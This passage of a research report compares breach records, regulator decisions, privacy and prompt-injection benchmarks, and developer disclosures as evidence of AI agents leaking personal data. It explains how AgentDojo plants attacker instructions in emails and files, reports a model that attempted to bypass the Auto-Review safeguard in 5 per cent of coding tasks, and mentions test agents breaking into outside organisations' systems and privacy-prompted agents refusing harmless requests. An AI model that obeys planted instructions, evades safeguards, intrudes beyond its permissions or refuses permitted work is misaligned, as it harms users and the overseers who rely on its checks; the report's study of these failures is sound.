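OpenAI challenged the decision, and the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled all of it because the Garante no longer had the power to adopt it. The Garante had been entitled to open the proceeding in January 2024, but the judge held that it should have transferred the case to Ireland once the Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish company that February.

The Garante had argued that it could still punish infringements that were complete before that date, such as a missed deadline in March 2023. The judge found no legal basis for treating these infringements separately. Doing so would also have forced the court to examine the nature of each infringement before it knew which regulator was in charge.

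The court did not consider OpenAI's other objections, including the one about notification. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) emphasises that the court therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had failed to notify the breach. The annulment removed the legal force of the Garante's finding of an infringement, but it does not show that the Garante had the facts wrong. Researchers can still use the dates and numbers as a regulator's account if they record the annulment.

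The Garante removed the decision from its website after the court suspended it in March 2025, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Copies survive elsewhere, but anyone who collects decisions only from regulators' sites would now miss this one. It makes sense to save decisions when they appear and to check later how courts ruled on them.

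The AEPD likewise closed its own investigation of ChatGPT, which had begun with complaints in April and May 2023, because Ireland had become responsible. Decisions about the large AI companies' own services may therefore come mostly from the few countries where those companies have their EU bases. This should matter less for agents that ordinary businesses deploy. If a Spanish hotel's agent leaks guests' data, the hotel is the controller and the case would normally stay in Spain, wherever the agent's supplier is based.

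### The closest decisions to an agent case

In its annual report, the AEPD reviews the main breach decisions of 2025 and attributes none of the breaches to an AI agent. There could still be such a case among its less prominent decisions or in another country. Three other Spanish cases in the same report come close to such a case in different ways.

The University of Vigo used an online platform that identified teachers and students by their national identity numbers. The AEPD found that the university had not introduced suitable security measures in time and had not designed the system to protect personal data. The platform disclosed the numbers without any attack, much as an agent could reveal data during normal work. But people had set up the platform to show those numbers, whereas an agent might choose which details to include.

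The Valencian International University did use AI, in software that monitored students' faces during online exams to check their identity. The AEPD fined the university €650,000 because it had no valid exception for processing biometric data and because less intrusive methods were available. Using the software would have been unlawful even if it had never made a mistake, so the case provides no evidence about how often or why such systems fail.

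The third case concerned Social Links, which demonstrated a tool that collected public social media posts and used a generative AI model to sort them into positive, negative and neutral. The AEPD closed the file because the demonstration showed only a chart of totals, and nothing proved that the company had processed personal data. Of the three systems, this one most resembles an agent's chain of steps, but the AEPD found no failure in it that the case could help explain.

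Searching regulators' decisions for "artificial intelligence" would find the exam software and the social media tool, neither of which leaked data, but could miss the University of Vigo's platform, which did. Researchers looking for agent failures would do better to start with breach decisions and read how each disclosure happened.

### Do decisions explain why a system failed?

A regulator has to determine whether someone broke the law, not why a system failed, so its decision may not explain an agent's failure. How much a decision explains depends largely on which rule the case involves. The findings in the last column are invented.

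| GDPR article | Question for the regulator | Possible finding about an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5(1)(f) and 32 | Was security adequate? | The agent could email outsiders without any check |
| 25 | Did the design protect personal data? | The agent could read every file although it needed one folder |
| 28 | Were the arrangements with suppliers in order? | The supplier moved the data to another model host without permission |
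| 33 | Did the controller notify the regulator in time? | Staff knew of the leak for three weeks |
| 34 | Did the controller tell the people affected? | The company wrote to only half of them |
| 35 | Did the controller assess a high-risk use beforehand? | Nobody assessed the risks before switching the agent on |

The Italian case supports the objection. The Garante charged OpenAI under Article 33 but not Article 32, so it had to establish when OpenAI learned of the bug and whom it told, but not whether better testing would have caught the faulty server change. The technical cause takes up one paragraph of a very long decision.

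A regulator's finding that security was inadequate may explain only part of what went wrong, because a regulator can prove that a safeguard was missing without proving that its absence caused the breach. In Santander Consumer Finance's case, the AEPD identified missing encryption and a missing risk analysis. Encryption would mainly have stopped the thief from reading the stolen data, so its absence explains why the damage was so serious, but not how the attacker got into Marktel's servers.

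A regulator may be able to rule against a company without knowing what happened, because the GDPR requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they follow its principles, including security. The Garante applied this rule to legal basis rather than security when it found against OpenAI, which could not prove that it had settled on a legal basis for training its models before ChatGPT's launch. A company whose agent leaves no usable logs could lose a security case for a similar reason, and the decision would leave the cause of the leak unknown.

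The reply is stronger for some parts of an agent failure than for others. Suppose a hotel's agent sends an invoice to the wrong one of two guests named García. A decision on security could well establish that the agent had access to every booking, that it could send emails without approval, and that the hotel learned of the error only when a guest complained. Those findings would be better evidence for coding permissions, autonomy and detection than most notifications offer. The regulator would not need to find out why the model chose the wrong García, because the hotel should have had a check in place whatever the reason. Another hotel could learn enough from the decision to avoid the same breach, but a developer trying to fix the model would need the agent's logs and a way to repeat the task.

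## What breach records and laboratory evaluations each show

To learn why an agent confuses two hotel guests with the same surname, researchers can give it the same task a thousand times in a laboratory, count the mistakes and read every step that led to them. They can't learn from these tests how long a real hotel would take to notice a mistake or what would happen to the guest.

### Tests with planted instructions

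*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test of prompt injection that researchers were still using two years later. It simulates an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The agent gets an ordinary task, such as paying a bill, and an attacker's instruction appears somewhere in the emails, files or web pages it reads along the way. The test pairs every ordinary task with every attacker's goal in the same setting, which makes 240 combinations for the office suite (40 tasks and 6 goals) and 629 across all four settings.

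A program scores each run by inspecting the simulated mailbox or bank account afterwards. If the user's security code has gone to the attacker's address, the attack counts as successful, regardless of what the agent wrote. The researchers did not use a language model as the judge because the planted instruction might manipulate it too.

In 2024 the models tested completed fewer than 66 per cent of their tasks even without an attack. Attacks on the best-performing agents succeeded in fewer than 25 per cent of cases, and in 8 per cent when a second program screened for planted instructions. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's instruction when they tried.

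Only some successful attacks in AgentDojo would count as personal data breaches. One attacker's goal is to obtain a security code, but others are to transfer as much money as possible or to book the most expensive hotel in Paris. A fraudulent transfer can ruin a customer financially without exposing anyone's data. The attack success rate therefore can't predict the number of notifiable breaches, even if real attacks resembled the simulated ones.

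The test has grown since. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes more than 900 combinations of tasks and attacks. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests 13 models from six providers in all four settings to examine whether a model that looks safer than another under some conditions also does under others. This matters to a bank choosing an agent because a ranking based on travel bookings may not hold for payments.

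### Tests without an attacker

Agents can also leak data when nobody is attacking them. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 493 invented situations. In one, John asks an agent to help with an email to his manager, and the agent finds in his calendar that he is talking to other companies about a job. The agent fails if the email reveals this.

The researchers collected the situations from US privacy rules, studies of vulnerable groups and suggestions by paid participants. They kept those that at least two of three reviewers considered sensitive. GPT-4 then wrote the details and simulated the calendar and inbox. Each tested model received the steps before the final message and had to write only that message. GPT-4 leaked information in 26 per cent of cases and Llama 3 70B in 39 per cent, even when instructed to protect privacy.

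Shao and colleagues wanted to find the worst cases, so they used vague instructions and filled the simulated accounts with material likely to cause a leak. Their results therefore don't measure how often leaks occur in ordinary correspondence.

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on whole tasks in working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum and GitLab, a site where programmers share code. Each of the 246 tasks comes with a chat, email thread or note that contains both the information the agent needs and sensitive facts it doesn't need. For example, an agent has to comment on a proposed code change using a chat that also mentions a colleague's upcoming absence. A language model checks whether each of the agent's actions includes any of the irrelevant sensitive facts.

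The table shows the results with the standard instructions and with added privacy instructions, which included worked examples.

| Model | Leaks, standard | Leaks, privacy instructions | Tasks completed, standard | Tasks completed, privacy instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 9% | 46% | 42% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46% | 18% | 34% | 32% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25% | 11% | 48% | 42% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 12% | 8% | 33% | 30% |
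| Llama 3.3 70B | 12% | 6% | 40% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 7% | 35% | 31% |

The privacy instructions reduced leaks in every model. They also reduced the number of completed tasks, mostly because agents refused harmless requests.

Leaks depended heavily on the kind of task. At least one model leaked data in 89 of the 96 tasks that asked for a new forum post, but in 1 of the 26 that asked for a product to be added to a wish list. Forum posts made up 39 per cent of the tasks, so the same models would have had lower leak rates on a benchmark with fewer of them.

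Zharmagambetov and colleagues also asked the models directly whether sharing each fact was acceptable, and concluded that the answers often make models look more careful than they are. Their comparison appears to contain a mistake, because its scores for behaviour match the task-completion scores elsewhere in the paper. With the privacy scores instead, the conclusion still holds for GPT-4o mini, which scored 89 per cent for its answers and 54 per cent for its actions. But both Llama models scored higher for their actions than for their answers, so the conclusion does not hold for them.

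### Collecting more data than the task needs

An agent has to obtain data before it can leak it. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests this earlier step with 1,182 tasks from 16 fields, including health care, finance and human resources. In its opening example, an agent needs a single vital sign but also retrieves the patient's national identity number and home address.

Before running any model, the researchers wrote down the minimum data for each task and checked that it was enough to complete the task. When the agent has to choose which fields of a record to retrieve, it can request two fields or all of them from the same tool. A program then searches everything the tools returned for items on a list of unnecessary data. There is no attacker, so any excess comes from the agent's own requests.

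All ten models collected unnecessary sensitive data. The rate ranged from 7 per cent of tasks for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, to 52 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, or about 614 of the 1,182 tasks. Because a model that refused every task would have a rate of zero, Zhang and colleagues also calculate the rate among completed tasks only, which ranged from 8 to 54 per cent.

Models that completed more tasks generally collected more unnecessary data, with a rank correlation of 0.82. But an agent can evidently complete most tasks without often collecting unnecessary data. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both completed about 86 per cent of the tasks, and GPT-5.1 collected unnecessary data in only 21 per cent.

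Breach records would contain very few cases of agents reading more than they need, because an agent with permission to open a patient file probably causes no notifiable breach by reading too much of it. The main exception in PrivacyPeek is a set of tasks in which the agent opens a file marked "do not read", which looks more like unauthorised access. Laboratory tests can therefore detect behaviour that makes later leaks more likely, which a regulator would usually hear of only after a leak.

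*GapLeak* (2026) examines a similar weakness in agents that fill in web forms. When a form asks for something the user hasn't provided, agents tend to continue with the task instead of giving up, and the data they expose may belong to other people. For example, a travel agency's booking form might ask for a companion's passport number, and the user's AI agent might find it in an old email and enter it.

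### What developers report about newer models

AI companies publish test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 covers prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8.

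The rule of three would put the upper limit on the attack success rate at 2.3 per cent only if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of all possible attacks. They are not, because attackers can study the published defences and invent new attacks. The result is therefore good evidence that Opus 5 resists known attacks, but weaker evidence that it will resist future ones.

An attack success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The last column shows what the success rate would be if each attempt independently had a 4.7 per cent chance of succeeding.

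| Attempts | Reported success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The large gap at 100 attempts suggests that some targets resist almost every attack while others fail quickly. A breach notification would normally describe one successful attack without giving the number of failed attempts before it, so researchers could not tell whether the agent failed on the first attempt or the hundredth.

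OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. For the GPT-5.6 generation, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes better resistance to instructions an attacker gives the model directly, but less reassuring results for instructions hidden in outside content. An agent's security therefore depends on its permissions and the controls around it. The customer sets these, so a developer's test can't determine how secure the finished system is.

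Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes an OpenAI test that comes closer to everyday work, simulating deployment on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It made no attempts to bypass a safeguard called Auto-Review, compared with a rate of 5 per cent for Sol. The test is unusual in having a known number of tasks that resemble real ones. But they are programming tasks inside an AI company, and a warning does not mean that a data breach occurred.

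### What tests can do that records cannot

Every evaluation described above has a known denominator. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, collected too much data in 614 of 1,182 tasks. Readers also know which model that was, whereas the AEPD has not named the model in its Spanish agent case.

Researchers can also repeat a test. Zharmagambetov and colleagues ran most of their evaluations three times and averaged the results, which reduces the effect of chance. They could also change the instructions while keeping everything else the same, so they have good grounds for attributing the drop in leaks to that change. By contrast, if a hotel's agent stops misdirecting invoices after a breach, the cause could be new instructions, a new model or fewer guests after the tourist season.

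Full logs can reveal failures that do no visible harm. PrivacyPeek's scoring program detects that the agent has received the home address even if the agent never uses it. A real clinic might keep the same kind of log, but nobody has a reason to read it unless something goes wrong.

The advantages of laboratory evaluations apply only to what they test. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) surveys research on agents and privacy and finds that every benchmark it covers tests a single point at which data can leak, such as a database or an agent's memory. A real leak can involve several such points. For example, an agent might read a diagnosis in a database, keep it in memory and include it in an email a week later, and none of those benchmarks tests that whole route.

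Benchmark results also go out of date quickly. PrivacyPeek, published in June 2026, covers no model newer than GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) five months later. Researchers can still rerun a benchmark on a new model within days, whereas a regulator may take years to decide a case about an older model.

### What records can contain that tests cannot

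Breach records concern real organisations and people, so they can include facts that have no equivalent in a laboratory. Actual records supply some of these facts for ordinary breaches:

| Fact | Does an actual breach record supply it? |
|---|---|
| Real permissions | Seldom in published records. Salesloft's own investigation explains how Drift's stolen keys opened customers' data. |
| Supplier chain | Yes. The AEPD found that ING's courier had passed work to two companies without authorisation. |
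| Time to detection | Yes. The Garante recorded almost seven hours between the start of the ChatGPT bug and the first user report. |
| Number of people affected | Yes. The attack on Marktel affected 60,170 customers of Orange Bank. |
| Staff behaviour | Yes. A Dutch medical assistant put patients' data into a chatbot, contrary to the practice's agreement. |
| Repair | Partly. Controllers must describe their measures, but published records rarely show whether these worked. |
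| Notice to victims | Yes. California publishes the letters. |

None of these examples is an agent failure. Breach records could supply the same facts about an agent failure, but no published record in the cases examined here does so yet. The figure of 83 days between the break-in and the warning in the Medicare incident comes from government and company disclosures, not from a breach notification.

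Time to detection is an especially clear example of why tests can't replace breach records. AgentDojo's program checks the mailbox as soon as a run ends, so it detects every successful attack immediately. In a real company, detection could take three hours or three months, depending on whether anyone reads the logs and whether the recipient complains. A model that rarely makes errors could do more damage in an office where nobody notices them than a more error-prone model under close supervision.

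Staff behaviour is also hard to simulate. A test can include an approval step, but volunteers who know they are in an experiment may read each email more carefully than a receptionist who has clicked "approve" 200 times that day.

### Two per cent in the laboratory, three leaks in the register

Suppose an insurer's agent leaks personal data in 2 per cent of test tasks, and the insurer's internal breach register contains three leaks by the same agent from the past year. The expected number of entries in the register is:

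entries = N × q × r

Here N is the number of real tasks, *q* is the share of them in which the agent leaks data, and *r* is the share of leaks that staff notice and record. Very different values of N, *q* and *r* produce the same three entries:

| Real tasks (N) | Share of leaks recorded (*r*) | Leaks behind the three entries | Real leak rate (*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 60 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 200 | 2% |
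| 10,000 | 50% | 6 | 0.06% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 6 | 0.0006% |

The highest leak rate in the table is 10,000 times the lowest. Without knowing the exposure and the recording rate, the insurer can't tell whether its agent does better or worse than in the laboratory.

The insurer also cannot predict the number of leaks in its register from the test result. A 2 per cent leak rate over 10,000 tasks would produce 200 leaks only if real tasks offered as many opportunities to leak as the test tasks. AgentDAM puts irrelevant sensitive facts into every task. If only one in 50 of the insurer's tasks contains such facts, 200 of its 10,000 tasks could leak them, and a 2 per cent leak rate among those gives 4 leaks. If staff record three quarters of the leaks, the register will have three entries. Those entries would be consistent with the laboratory result, although the leak rate across all the insurer's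 tasks is only 0.04 per cent.

Chance adds further uncertainty. If three leaks reach the register in one year, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the long-run average is 0.6 to 8.8 a year. A test that finds 20 leaks in 1,000 tasks gives a much more precise estimate, with an interval of about 1.2 to 3.1 per cent, but that estimate applies only to the test tasks.

The insurer could find N in the agent's logs and estimate *r* by having someone check a random sample of completed tasks for leaks missing from the register. But with 6 leaks in 10,000 tasks, a sample of 2,000 would contain only about one, so even an organisation with complete logs would have to check many tasks to measure such rare failures.

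### AI incident databases

Researchers can also study real failures through AI incident databases. Popchanovska and colleagues assembled 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, far more than the handful of AI cases in published breach records. Most of these entries concern AI failures other than leaks by agents.

Each entry in that dataset is based on a single news article, so if the article is wrong about what the AI did, the entry is too. Selection is a bigger problem for ordinary office errors, because journalists are unlikely to write about an invoice sent to the wrong hotel guest.

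Popchanovska and colleagues classified the responses that the articles reported for 6,893 entries, including restrictions on a system, lawsuits, compensation and denials. But they did not verify whether anyone carried out the reported measures. A news report of a company's promise to fix its agent is no better evidence that the company fixed it than the same promise in a breach notification.

Incident databases can also include near misses, which breach law leaves out. A collection of cases is enough to find problems that developers overlook, even if nobody knows how common each problem is. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) compared 874 entries in the AI Incident Database with the concerns of people who build software on existing AI models, and combined this with 16 interviews and a survey of 86 practitioners. The developers generally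 knew about the risks, but often took inadequate precautions when preparing a project and choosing a model.

### Reports that AI laws require

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days. A provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and violations of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, a leak of personal data could qualify.

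Article 73 is limited to "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's credit. An agent that rejects applicants and leaks their CVs could come under it, but an agent that emails hotel invoices normally would not.

The EU has also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Reports under Article 73 will therefore provide little evidence before 2028, and the article does not require authorities to publish them. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office under Article 55.

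California already requires large developers of advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to do so within 72 hours, starting on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both laws target severe dangers, such as loss of control over a model, and place the reporting duty on the developer, so a hotel whose agent leaks one guest's invoice does not have to report the leak under either law.

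### Developers' own disclosures

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems in summer 2026, and that the EU's AI Office responded by sending both companies formal requests for information. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these documents insufficient.

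*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission could open formal investigations in December 2026 or January 2027. However, the AI Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing. If they are right, the public will still depend largely on what developers choose to disclose about those incidents.

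Developers hold the most detailed evidence, including logs and the exact model version, but they also decide when to publish and what to leave out. Disclosures can still change how a developer assesses its own models. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

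### Which source would catch which failure

The next table shows where each of the five roles of AI in a breach is most likely to appear. It describes what each source could include, not how many cases it has included so far.

| Source | Attacker's tool | Own agent errs | Own agent or its connections exploited | Outside agent intrudes | Staff paste data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory evaluations | Yes, in misuse tests | Yes | Prompt injection, but not ordinary theft of keys | Partly, in tests of whether agents respect limits | No |
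| Breach records | Yes, if the victim recognises the agent | Yes, above the notification threshold | Yes | Yes, but it may look like an attack | Yes |
| AI incident databases | If the press reports it | Mostly striking cases | Mostly large cases | Yes, once public | If the press reports it |
| Article 73 reports | Unlikely | High-risk systems only | High-risk systems only | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| California and New York reports | Catastrophic cases only | Catastrophic cases only | Catastrophic cases only | Catastrophic cases only | No |
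| Developers' disclosures | If the developer detects the misuse | If the developer learns of it | If the developer learns of it | Yes, especially in its own tests | Unlikely |

The first row includes misuse because Anthropic also tested Opus 5 for malicious use of coding and computer-use agents. These tests measure whether the model helps a simulated attacker, so a failure means that a safeguard did not work.

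Breach records are the only source in the table that could cover all five roles across ordinary businesses, but they are also the most likely to contain a case that no one can recognise.

### Would better incident reporting make breach records redundant?

Data protection law is an unlikely starting point for learning from agent failures. A report designed for this purpose would include the model version, the agent's instructions and permissions, the log, and the number of similar tasks that succeeded. It would also cover incidents such as deleted source code and emails that a filter blocked in time. A supplier could report a fault once for all its customers. For an engineer trying to prevent the next failure, a breach notification about the same event might add only the number of people affected.

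An AI incident report depends on someone recognising that AI was involved, whereas a breach notification is due whatever the cause, so the record can exist before anybody suspects an agent. If a supplier discovers in March that its agent has been mixing up customers since October, a regulator can search the notifications since October for that supplier's customers. This works only if the notifications name the supplier, but they don't have to mention AI.

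Breach records also cover mistakes by people. An AI incident database might contain 50 cases of agents emailing files to the wrong person, but no cases of receptionists doing the same. Breach records include both, reported on the same form and under the same legal threshold. Judging whether replacing a hotel receptionist with an agent has made guests' data safer requires records of human mistakes as well as exposure data, such as how many emails each sends.

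The two kinds of report also come from different parties. A developer or supplier would write most AI incident reports, while the organisation that used the agent writes the breach notification. Their interests differ, so a hotel may want to blame the agent while its supplier blames the hotel's settings. Having two accounts of one event makes it easier to spot what either has left out, and having two separate lists of events allows a capture-recapture estimate of the total number.

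With good incident reporting, researchers would therefore need breach notifications much less to explain how agents fail, but would still need them to compare agents with people and to find unreported cases. The argument that breach notifications would become redundant also depends on a reporting system that covers ordinary office agents, and none of the laws described here creates one. If legislators create one, a shared reference number on the breach notification and the incident report would let researchers match the hotel's account of a leak with the supplier's log.
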